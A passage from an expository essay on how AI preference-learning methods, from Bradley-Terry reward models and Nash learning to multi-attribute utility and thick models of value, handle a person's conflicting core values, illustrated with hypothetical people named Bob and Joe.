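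Some reward models can represent circular preferences. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each answer a position instead of a score. In the simplest version, the positions are like points on a clock face, and each answer beats any answer less than half a turn clockwise from it. With A at twelve o'clock, B at four and C at eight, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a fourth answer placed anywhere on the clock could not beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are still cycles in which no other answer can beat every member. Their model therefore adds an ordinary score to the circular part. Built on a small language model, it improved on earlier reward models by 1.23 per cent on a standard benchmark.

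That is a modest gain, although the benchmark wasn't designed around people like Bob. A model of this kind could predict his choices among the three jobs correctly, but it wouldn't represent pay, meaning and family as the reasons for them. It would therefore have little basis for an answer if he asked about a fourth job that differed in all three.

### How hidden shifts become a Borda count

Equal scores are a special case of a more general result. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's answers but isn't in the learner's data, such as who is answering, what day it is, or which criterion they are using. If Bob's learner knew which value he was following each time, it could learn a separate, accurate set of scores for each of his three values. Without that information, it has to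 blend the three sets into one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training blends conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins, on average, against the others. The result holds when the learner compares all pairs equally often, has unlimited data and can give each option any score.

If the model predicts that an option will win 55 per cent of its comparisons and the option really wins 60 per cent, raising its score improves the fit. Training stops when every option's predicted win rate equals its real one. A higher score always goes with a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options by how often they win. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and real win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

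This order isn't always what one would expect from the person's choices. Suppose Joe follows his faith three times in five and his wish for love two times in five:

| Option | Rank by faith | Rank by love | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celibate, present church | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Partner, accepting church | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Partner, no religion | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Joe chooses the celibate life over each of the others 60 per cent of the time. But the fitted model gives the accepting church the highest score, because he always chooses it over having no religion. The model predicts that he would choose the accepting church over the celibate life about 58 per cent of the time, but he does so 40 per cent of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every rival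 head to head.

If the learner had never asked about leaving religion, the celibate life would have scored highest. So which life scores highest for Joe depends on whether the questions included a life he never ranks first. Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem, in which adding near-duplicates of one option can change the scores of the others. One remedy gives less weight to options that resemble many others, but someone must then decide what counts as similar, and an engineer may treat two churches as interchangeable when Joe sees them as very different.

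The Borda count tends to favour options that are acceptable from every point of view. Such a compromise may well be right for Bob, but not for Joe on the stricter reading of his faith. The training method favours the middle option in both cases, without any information to distinguish them.

A second problem is that comparisons show how often a value is preferred but not how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help students with college applications. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

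The same could happen within one person. Suppose Bob is choosing between a promotion and his present job. Four times in five he thinks about money, and the promotion seems better by 1 point. One time in five he thinks about his children, and it seems worse by 10. On average the promotion is worse by 1.2 points, but he chooses it 80 per cent of the time, so the model scores it higher by 1.39. This matters a lot for core values, because something can be central to a person's life without being on their mind very often.

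Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovery is possible when the hidden shifts disturb every option in the same random way, as general moodiness might. But a value conflict usually affects options differently. When Joe turns from faith to love, he values the celibate life less and the others more, while his view of a compromise may hardly change.

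Halpern and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, the worst-case loss grows as people choose more reliably. When someone sometimes picks the slightly worse option, those slips show how close the two options are; without them, the choices show only which option the person prefers. An alternative called Nash learning looks for a lottery over options that no other option beats on average. Its worst-case loss is about half the minimum worst-case loss for standard training. It would give each of Bob's three jobs a one-in-three chance, which represents his conflict quite faithfully, though few people would want to choose a career by lottery.

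Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models trained on a real dataset of chatbot answers, in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model trained on the harmlessness comparisons alone did so less than 4 per cent of the time, and one trained on the mixture about 25 per cent. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging which answers were helpful, so dropping a criterion wasn't a solution either.

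The paper's remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the mixture. The drop showed that the model was missing a factor, even though it had no data on which criterion each rater had used. This is encouraging for detecting conflict, but the raters had clear instructions to use one criterion or the other, and Joe has none. A wide range of scores could also come from carelessness.

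A good fit also doesn't prove that the learner has found what matters to someone. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers people who judge partly by habit, such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. If the habit ranks the options consistently, the Bradley–Terry model can represent it perfectly, and the scores can then reverse the order the person would reach by thinking it over. For example, Joe might choose his present church every time because he has always gone there, and his comparisons would show no conflict.

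### The case for assuming consistency

Researchers still assume a single consistent ranking partly because it leaves much less to estimate. With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, and a learner that made no assumptions would have to estimate a choice rate for each. A single-score model needs only 99 numbers, since only the differences between scores matter, and it also covers pairs that nobody has asked about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are critics of the approach, say that any practical alternative should keep the compactness of utility functions, and they call the assumption that people maximise their preferences "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics.

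Assuming consistent preferences also gives fairly good predictions. If the rankings that Regenwetter and colleagues describe change only slightly, one set of scores will summarize them decently. Huang and colleagues gained only a little by adding a circular part, which suggests that one set of scores is also a decent summary of the pooled data that AI developers use. There is little reason to use anything more complicated to predict which film Bob will enjoy tonight.

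The third reason is that consistent preferences may be the ones people ought to have. The usual illustration is the stamp collector who paid to go round in a circle, and there is a similar argument against gaps in a person's preferences. Suppose Bob can't rank a job at a charity against a job at a law firm, and still couldn't if either paid £500 a year more. He works at the charity, moves to the law firm, and then moves back to the charity for £500 a year less than it first paid him. He had no preference against either move, but he prefers the job at its original salary to the one he has now.

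Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 version of the money-pump argument as the most extensive. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete, and then uses completeness to argue for transitivity and the other conditions that let a utility function represent someone's preferences. If he is right, a method that fills the gaps in Bob's preferences could arguably describe a more rational Bob.

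### Why gaps need not be exploitable

Bob can escape this money pump by never accepting an offer he likes less than one he has already turned down, a rule Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit to Elliott Thornley. He can leave the charity for the law firm, but he can't then return for £500 less, because he has already given up the same job at the higher salary. He still has no preference between charity work and law. Sami Petersen has formalized this idea as a rule for choosing over time and argues that an agent who follows it is safe from money pumps even with incomplete preferences.

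A drawback of the rule is that Bob's choices depend on his past. A colleague with the same preferences who never worked at the charity could accept the lower salary. This violates a principle Gustafsson defends, that only the options still ahead should affect what it is rational to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies strongly challenge that principle. Remembering what you gave up seems like ordinary good sense, at least for a human. Following the rule would be harder for an AI assistant that handled each request separately, since it would need a record of the offers Bob had already refused.

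According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists don't require a person's preferences to be complete, only that the person could fill in the gaps without contradicting the preferences they already have. Bob can do that in at least two ways, by ranking the charity first or the law firm first. So even if he ought to fill the gap, a learner can't work out from the argument which way he should fill it.

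A more basic problem with using money pumps to defend a learning method is that they are arguments about what someone's preferences should be, while a learner has to find out what they are. If Bob's preferences have gaps, a complete set of scores misdescribes him, whether or not he is being irrational.

### What Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to

The main objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* is that a utility function assumes people can always weigh their values against each other and decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor consider the two equally good.

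They cite experiments as evidence that real people have such gaps. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, by Cettolin and Riedl, about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference. This supports the claim that the standard models are only approximations. It is weaker evidence about core values, because people can depart from those models for many reasons, including uncertainty about what they want.

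Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose describing human decisions in three stages instead. A person first evaluates the options by each relevant value separately. They then try to weigh these evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, they decide what to do. In these terms, Bob's evaluations of the three jobs stay the same, but his weighing changes because a different value dominates each time. A single-score model is fitted only to the final decisions, so it can't distinguish a man whose weighing keeps shifting from a woman who had nothing to weigh.

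They accept that people are usually willing to weigh their values within a particular task, and that a utility function can then represent their preferences well enough. For example, an assistant could use Joe's past choices to predict when he would miss choir practice for a date. They object to extending the same scores to the question of how he should live, because he may not have done any weighing there for the scores to reflect.

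In that case an assistant might steer people towards particular careers because its scores ranked those careers highest, even though the people had not yet formed a preference. The scores for Bob's three jobs should be equal, but with finite data they never quite will be. If he happened to worry about money on a few more of the days when someone asked him, job A would score slightly higher. Halpern and colleagues point out that training a language model on such scores can turn a small gap into a large difference in what the model recommends.

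## What kind of model can represent conflicting values?

If an assistant has only one score for each job Bob is considering, it can't tell him what he would give up by taking that job. A richer model might keep his values separate, leave some jobs unranked, or describe in words what he would have to do to live by each value. Researchers have proposed models that do each of these things, though few designed them for people like Bob or Joe.

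### One score for each value

The simplest change is to score every option on each value, then add up the scores, weighted by how much each value matters. This is a basic form of multi-attribute utility, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 book on decisions with several objectives. Suppose that on each value, the best of Bob's three jobs scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0. If his weights are 0.5 for pay, 0.2 for meaning and 0.3 for family time, job A totals 0.65, job B 0.45 and job C 0.40.

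The separate scores are more useful to Bob than the total alone because he can see that job A is the best of the three for pay and the worst for meaning. An assistant can also assess a fourth job that nobody has asked him about. A job that scores 0.6 for pay, 0.7 for meaning and 0.6 for family time would total 0.62, just behind job A.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn a model like this from two kinds of question. They ask which of two courses of action better serves a particular value, which teaches the learner that value's scores, and which one the person prefers overall, which teaches it the weights. People can answer that the two are equal, but not that they are torn between them. The method assumes that people in a society nearly agree on what each value means,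 and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example. This assumption is much less plausible for Joe's faith, since he and a member of an accepting church could both be devout Christians and disagree about what their religion requires.

Fixed weights settle every conflict in advance. Job A beats job C by 0.25 whether Bob is at peace with the choice or agonises over it. A plain weighted sum also can't rank some compromises first, whatever the weights. Suppose one life scores 0.45 both by Joe's faith and by his wish for love, while two others each score 1 by a different one of these values and 0 by the other. One of the two extreme lives always totals at least 0.5, so the compromise never comes first. Joe might still choose it, as the only life that doesn't completely fail one of his core values. A more flexible formula can rank the compromise first. With equal weights and the square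 roots we used for Bob's timetable, the compromise would total 0.67 and each extreme 0.5. But every such formula still produces a single ranking.

Some people won't trade one value off against another. Joe might think that no amount of love could make up for the smallest breach of his faith, and consider his love life only when two options serve his faith equally well. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) represents this kind of priority with lexicographic utilities, which compare options by one value first and use the next only to break ties. The paper's aim is to make an AI system put a shutdown instruction ahead of any task. A lexicographic model of Joe would capture his rule for deciding, but not how miserable the rule might make him.

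### Agreement among several scores

A model can also keep many sets of weights and rank A above B only when every set ranks A above B. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that a set of utility functions can represent any preferences over lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes) that satisfy the standard conditions of expected utility theory, except that some pairs may be unranked. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, the model is ordinary expected utility, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes.

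Suppose Joe is sure that his faith deserves between 50 and 70 per cent of the weight, but can't say more than that. With invented scores for three lives, the model works like this:

| Life | Score by faith | Score by love | Total with 50% on faith | Total with 70% on faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celibate, present church | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Partner, accepting church | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
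| Partner, no religion | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The celibate life and the life in an accepting church both score higher than leaving religion at each end of the range, and therefore everywhere in between. But each scores higher than the other at one end, so the model leaves them unranked. They would still be unranked if the accepting church were slightly closer to home, adding 0.01 to that life's total. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument, whether one explains it by parity, vagueness or incomparability.

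The model also distinguishes Joe from someone who doesn't care. For the woman who tosses a coin between jobs, every function in her set scores the jobs equally, while Joe's functions rank his options differently. But the model can't represent how much is at stake. A person choosing between a cheaper sandwich and a tastier one could have two unranked options, just as Joe does.

If the set of functions is too broad, the model ranks very little. If we included functions that depend only on pay, only on meaning or only on family, all three of Bob's jobs would be unranked, because at least two of his values rank any two of the jobs in opposite orders. The model also can't reproduce the circle in his choices, because if every function puts A above B and B above C, every function also puts A above C. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under risk and uncertainty, theorists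 have mostly dropped either completeness or transitivity and kept the other, although the study's participants violated both. A model that drops both is possible in principle, but nobody has yet put one in the standard form for choices under risk or tested it on data.

Joe's unranked options can also cause trouble for an assistant that expects a complete ranking. Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which a robot has to learn what a person wants, and can then act, do nothing or leave the decision to the person. They prove that someone who must keep choosing between options they can't compare will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently each time. In this game, a robot that is confident about what a person wants has less reason to defer to them if it also considers them irrational. So an assistant that mistook Joe's conflict for poor judgement might be more inclined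 to decide for him.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A learner can reproduce the circle in Bob's choices by estimating how often he would choose each option over each of the others, without assuming that the options have scores. Munos and colleagues did this in Nash learning, the method that gave each of Bob's three jobs an equal chance. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) explains that the learner looks for the choice rates that make the recorded comparisons most probable, much as in ordinary reward modelling. Nash learning's preference model reduces to Bradley–Terry if it can use only differences between scores.

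When Bob's preferences among jobs form a circle, no job beats all the others, so Nash learning defines the best answer through a game. Two players each pick a job for Bob, and the player whose job he would choose wins. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a player's payoff is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. The solution is a lottery over jobs that no opponent can beat on average, and at least one such lottery always exists.

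Suppose Bob thinks about pay 40 per cent of the time, and about meaning and family 30 per cent each. He then chooses A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time, and C over A 60 per cent of the time. The unbeatable lottery gives A a 40 per cent chance, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent. C gets twice the chance that B does, even though Bob thinks about family, for which C is the best job, as often as he thinks about meaning, for which B is the best. The lottery depends on which jobs beat which and by how much, so its percentages don't measure how much each value matters to him.

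Halpern and colleagues point out that when preferences form a circle, the lottery spreads over the competing options and so shows that the disagreement is unresolved. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that the solution has to mix options when a majority prefers none of them. But if one option beats every rival, the lottery always picks it. The Joe who follows his faith three times in five chooses the celibate life over either alternative 60 per cent of the time, so Nash learning would recommend celibacy with certainty. This corrects the Bradley–Terry ranking, which wrongly put the accepting church first, but it doesn't show that Joe would choose differently the other 40 per cent of the time. If he followed his faith two times in five instead, the recommendation would switch entirely to the accepting church.

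A lottery makes more sense for a group than for one person. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines the preferences in Nash learning as those of "a randomly chosen annotator". A chatbot can vary its answers so that people with different tastes each sometimes get what they like. Bob might be happy to vary his evenings this way, but he can hold only one of these jobs at a time.

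Models can learn circular preferences from suitable data. Huang and colleagues built artificial comparisons in which three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. Their models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, and then learned the cycle, which brought it close to 100. The simplest circular model, which gives each answer a position in only two dimensions, never learned the cycle.

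### Keeping the evidence on both sides

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model conflict within one person more directly. They study how people want an automated system to make decisions, such as who should receive a kidney. Their running example is a runaway trolley that will hit one of two groups. Someone may want the system to save as many people as possible, protect members of their family, and avoid disproportionately harming any protected group. Each of these priorities has its own complete, transitive ranking of all the rules the system could follow, and a weight for how much it matters.

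The important difference from multi-attribute utility lies in how the priorities combine. For a choice between two options, the model works as follows:

1. For each priority, find how much better one option is than the other by that priority alone. The largest possible gap is 1.
2. Multiply each gap by the priority's weight. Add up the evidence for the first option, and separately the evidence for the second.
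3. Add the two totals to find how much is at stake, and subtract one from the other to find which option is ahead.
4. If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum is high enough but the difference is small compared with it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a clear preference.

Flanigan and Si think the basic elements apply to many kinds of decision, so we can try them on Joe. Suppose his faith has a weight of 0.55 and his love life 0.45. If we set both thresholds at 0.25, he is in conflict when the difference is less than a quarter of the sum.

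| Joe's choice | Evidence for the first | Evidence for the second | Sum | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celibate life, or a life with a partner | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Conflict |
| One choir practice, or an evening when his partner needs him | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.30 | Prefers the second |
| A hymn book he likes, or a slightly duller one | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Indifference |

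The difference is 0.10 for both the two lives and the two hymn books. A Bradley–Terry model that uses only this difference would predict the same choice rate for both, about 73 per cent at the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations. The sum distinguishes a man who is torn from a man who mildly prefers one thing. "Indifference" is an odd word for the hymn books, since Joe likes one better and has no reason against it. The model classifies any choice with little at stake as indifference, which is a reason to set that threshold low.

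Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and similar models are a special case of theirs. In this case, both thresholds are zero, which rules out conflict and indifference, and each priority can be applied to a single case without considering how the rule treats other cases. Such a set of priorities can be converted to ordinary scores by giving each option the weighted sum of its merits. The difference between two scores is then the evidence for one option minus the evidence for the other, which is all that Bradley–Terry uses. Conversely, an ordinary score can be treated as a single priority.

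### Priorities that single choices can't reveal

People also care about patterns of decisions, which breaks the second condition. Suppose a system has to give out two equally useful goods, one at a time, to Ann or Ben, and a woman wants them to get one each. If we ask her who should get the first good, the right answer is whoever won't get the second, but she isn't told who that is. Flanigan and Si assume that she considers every way the system might give out the second good and weights them equally. The reasons for choosing Ann and Ben then cancel exactly, so her wish for equality has no effect on her answer.

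They prove that no learner can recover the weight of such a priority from questions about single cases, even with unlimited data. Any weight from zero to just below 1 could produce the same pattern of answers, because changing the weight has the same effect as changing how noisy the answers are. Suppose the woman puts 90 per cent of her weight on equality and 10 per cent on favouring family, and Ann is her sister. The learner can tell from her answers only that she favours Ann, so it recommends giving Ann both goods. By the woman's own priorities, that rule scores 0.10 and an even split scores 0.95.

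In other cases the priority does affect the answers, but the learner infers the wrong priority from them. If the woman wanted Ann to get slightly more than half of the goods, giving everything to Ben would be a little worse than giving everything to Ann, so her answers would lean towards Ann each time. A learner that treats each case as separate could fit these answers perfectly and infer that Ann should always get everything, even though the woman wants a nearly even split.

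Core values often concern patterns of choices, because people try to fulfil them over time. Bob may want to see about half of his daughter's football matches and spend the other Saturdays on work he is proud of. Whether he should miss this week's match depends on how many others he will miss. If he were asked about imaginary Saturdays one at a time, his answers might not reveal to a learner that he wants this balance.

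In real life Bob would probably remember that he missed the last three matches, and that would affect his answer. The cancellation depends on people treating every possible background alike, but many would assume a likely one. A learner that recorded the background, or asked Bob to compare two whole seasons, would be more likely to discover what he wants.

### Forced answers and indecision reports

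Flanigan and Si are also concerned about what happens when people must choose while conflicted. They looked for signs of indecision in the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 kidney interviews, in which each participant talked through three decisions. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, such as going back and forth, hedging or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on two or more decisions. One participant, who had to choose between giving ten more years to a patient with a dependent and twenty to a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." That sounds like conflict, though people can also hedge because they don't care much.

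To test how forced answers affect learning, Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities, one for each feature of the candidates they had to compare. The learner knew what the priorities were and had to estimate their weights, assuming that the answers followed a Bradley–Terry model. The simulated people did follow it when they had a clear preference. When they were in conflict or indifferent, they did one of three other things:

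| What people did when undecided | Average loss from the learned rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important priority that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Losses are measured as shares of the difference between the best and worst available choices, according to the person's true weights. The learned rules did well on average but sometimes did very badly. The errors in the weights were larger, between 14 and 24 per cent of the maximum possible. When people fell back on their most important priority, the learner gave that priority 0.13 too much weight on average. Joe might do this by deferring to his church whenever he felt torn, and a learner would then underestimate how much he wants a partner.

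The simulations also tested letting people report indecision instead of picking an option. At thresholds of 0.4, a learner that used these reports needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014. Forced answers left an error of 0.16, even though the simulated people answered exactly as the learner assumed. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34.

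Reports of indecision help because they rule out many more possible weights than forced answers do. A forced answer indicates which side is probably ahead, while a report of conflict indicates that the two sides are nearly balanced. Allowing these reports still helped when the learner also had to estimate the thresholds. Forced answers did better only at the highest thresholds, where the simulated people were undecided about almost everything.

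Surprisingly, whether people said they were in conflict or just undecided made almost no difference to the learner when it estimated weights. An adviser would still need to know whether Joe was torn or unconcerned, so there is good reason to ask even if the answer doesn't speed up learning.

Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people, unlike simulated ones, might report indecision to avoid the effort of choosing, and that the gains could be smaller if the learner chose its questions less carefully. Their measure of loss also assumes that the best rule is the one with the highest weighted total, although they say the person may not prefer that rule. Even if a learner found Joe's weights of 0.55 and 0.45 exactly, he could reasonably deny that a difference of 0.10 settles how he should live.

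### Describing values in words

Flanigan and Si's simulations start with a list of priorities, but an assistant would first have to find out what Joe's are. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities, asking why they gave particular answers, and using any new priority to reinterpret earlier answers. The difficult part is turning a phrase such as "living faithfully" into something a learner can use to rank lives.

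*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary text has too little structure to represent conflicting values. If a developer tells an AI system to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle whether it would be helpful to supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind the questions. Preferences have more structure, because they rank options, but they leave out the reasons for the ranking. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which describe values in words but restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to each other.

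In one version, a value is a set of things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice and cares about for more than their usefulness. A model could also record that someone values honesty because it makes trust possible. If honesty conflicts with tact, the person may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the people they talk to, that explains when each should come first. This resembles Chang's account of how people settle conflicts between unlike values. A new value can count as an improvement on an old one if it corrects an error or omission, which provides a way to distinguish growth from drift under outside pressure.

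A description of Joe's faith along these lines might list honesty before God, the company of people who have known him since childhood, care for the sick, and obedience to his church's teaching on sex. Only the last necessarily conflicts with having a partner. A score for "faith" would hide this distinction, which affects whether a different church could offer him a new way to pursue what he values or would require him to give something up.

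The main working example is moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to several users, including a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people wanted ChatGPT to say "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". When the interviewer asked them to reflect, they talked about whether the girl could consult mentors with more life experience, and how her choice related to her own faith and conscience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation, and these judgements formed a graph.

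These interviews are good at finding what lies behind a slogan, but they could misrepresent Joe. If he holds the stricter reading of his faith, obedience to doctrine may be exactly what he cares about. An interviewer that treated it as a slogan might replace it with something gentler, such as a relationship with God, and his conflict would seem to disappear. In the reported result, 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, but this is evidence about a way of making collective decisions and doesn't address the risk of misrepresenting someone like Joe. Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical".

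### One language model, two sets of preferences

Another approach leaves the values inside a language model and trains it to act on either side of a conflict. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, call this preference-paired fine-tuning. They pair a situation, such as an investment decision, with two opposite preferences, such as taking risks and avoiding them, and train the model to give the right answer for each in the same training step. A small model trained on only one side got worse at the other. For example, one scored 85 per cent on its own side and 35 per cent on the opposite one. With paired training, it scored 88 and 82 per cent.

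The paper's highest accuracy, 96.67 per cent, comes from questions about AI models making things up, seeking short-term reward and flattering users, which have little to do with human values. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs reached the same accuracy. Wang and colleagues built a more relevant test, a dataset called Value Conflict Dilemma. Its questions set risk-taking against caution, competition against collaboration, immediate rewards against later ones, and intuition against analysis. The best accuracy there was 88.88 per cent, compared with 86.62 for ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs. When the model had to select every option that fitted a preference, instead of just one, its best score fell to 62.33 per cent.

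Even this dataset tests whether a model can switch between two profiles, not whether it can represent conflict within a person. Each question comes with the preference that the model should follow, so the model never has to deal with both preferences at once. GPT-4o wrote the questions and assigned each option to one side. Human annotators checked 200 of the situations and confirmed that nearly every option fitted only one side, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign of quality. It also means the dataset has almost no compromise options. A model could get every question right without recognising that someone who chose one side was giving anything up.

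Switching profiles could still be useful for someone whose preferences change with the situation, such as a person who takes risks at work but avoids them with their savings. A similar model trained on Joe's values could let an assistant give him the advice he would want on Sunday morning or on Friday night. But if he asked how to live with both sets of values, someone would have to tell the assistant which set to use. A dataset that tests for conflict would have to give the model both of a person's values together. Researchers could then check whether the model identified what the person would give up with each option, offered a compromise where the values allowed one, and identified cases where they didn't.

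### What value fulfilment theory requires

Value fulfilment theory depends on whether a person's values conflict, how they support one another, what counts as success, whether the person could reinterpret a value, and how values change over a life. A model would have to represent all of these to help Joe live well by his own values.

| Model | Standards of success | Links between values | Reinterpretation | Change over time |
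|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted scores | Only as scores | Only through a more complex formula | Requires new scores | Requires new weights |
| Set of utility functions | Only as scores | No reasons recorded | Could include several readings | Requires a new set |
| Circular preferences | No | No | No | Requires new comparisons |
| Separate priorities | Yes, if someone defines them | Only as separate rankings | Requires new definitions | Can value patterns, but priorities stay fixed |
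| Structured descriptions | Yes, in words | Yes | Yes | Can distinguish growth from drift |
| Paired fine-tuning | No | No | No | Switches profiles only |

Standards of success are hard to learn from comparisons because people can be wrong about whether they meet them. A father whose children dread his coming home might always choose the option he believes makes him a good parent, and a model of his choices would repeat his mistake. Weighted scores or separate priorities could avoid the mistake if they measured how his children were doing, but someone, ideally the father, would have to decide that this was the relevant standard.

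Adding up separate scores also misses how values depend on each other. If Joe's closest friendships are all in his church, leaving it would damage those friendships as well as his faith. A weighted model could include a term for this combination, and Flanigan and Si's priorities could each reflect part of the loss. But only a structured description would record that the friendships depend on the church. An adviser would need to know this before suggesting that Joe keep his friends and change congregations.

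Flanigan and Si come close to representing reinterpretation. They note that there may be several reasonable ways to turn a priority into numbers, and that the person may not know which is right. For example, saving as many people as possible could be measured by how often the system does so, or treated as a requirement that it must never break. The same question applies to Joe's faith, since a compromise can help him only if living faithfully is a matter of degree. Flanigan and Si's method fixes the definition before it learns the weights, so it would treat a switch from one reading to the other as a change to the model.

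None of the models predicts how a person's values will develop, although the best life for Joe depends partly on that. Wang and colleagues say their method doesn't yet track preferences over the long term. Edelman and colleagues offer a standard for judging a change after someone has described it, but Joe and his church might disagree about whether losing his belief in damnation would be a correction or a mistake.

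The most promising design for someone like Joe would combine structured descriptions with separate priorities. Joe could describe what his faith and his love life each require, correct the descriptions, and say when he was torn. The model could then add up the evidence on each side without assuming that the larger total should win. This design would still depend on Joe's ability to explain himself, and his explanations might not match his choices.

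## Can a value conflict be inferred from what a person does and says?

Suppose Joe goes to his church every Sunday. Over one year he also installs a dating app six times, deletes it within a day or two each time, and goes on two dates. He may be torn between his faith and his wish for a partner, but other explanations fit the same record:

- He values only celibacy and sometimes gives in to a temptation.
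- He doesn't much care about romance and installs the app when he is bored.
- He mistakenly believes that his church allows gay men to date if they stay chaste.
- A colleague talks him into it whenever they have lunch, and the learner doesn't know about the lunches.
- He has never dated before and is finding out whether he likes it.

These men need different help. The tempted man might be grateful for software that blocks the app, while the torn man might feel that someone had made his decision for him.

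### Any goal can fit any behaviour

A learner might hope to settle the matter by watching Joe for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of watching is enough. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions. All the person's skill, bias and weakness of will belongs to the planner. The argument has four steps:

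1. Assume that the learner already knows what Joe would do in every possible situation. Watching him can't teach it anything more, because it can predict all his actions.
2. The learner now has to split this behaviour into a planner and a reward. A split fits if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly what Joe does.
3. Whatever reward the learner proposes, some planner makes it fit. For example, a planner could ignore the reward and simply do what Joe does.
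4. So Joe's behaviour can't rule out any reward unless the learner assumes something about his planner.

This ambiguity is more severe than the usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. Researchers can reduce the usual ambiguity by watching the person in more environments, but they can't do that here because step 1 already covers every situation.

The usual response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. They then construct three splits that fit any behaviour:

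| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Joe |
|---|---|---|
| Does what Joe does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | He wants nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Joe does, 0 for anything else | He is perfectly rational and wanted to install and delete the app each time |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Joe does, 0 for anything else | He always does the thing he least wants to do |

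Any split that fits must reproduce Joe's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of these three adds only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest splits possible. A believable account of Joe would probably be longer, because it would have to specify the strength of each of his biases. For instance, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and a full account of a shopper would have to include the fact that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

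We can also reverse both the reward and the planner in any split without changing the behaviour, and the program is hardly any longer. So we can't use simplicity to tell a Joe who wants to be faithful and usually succeeds from a Joe who wants to be unfaithful and usually fails.

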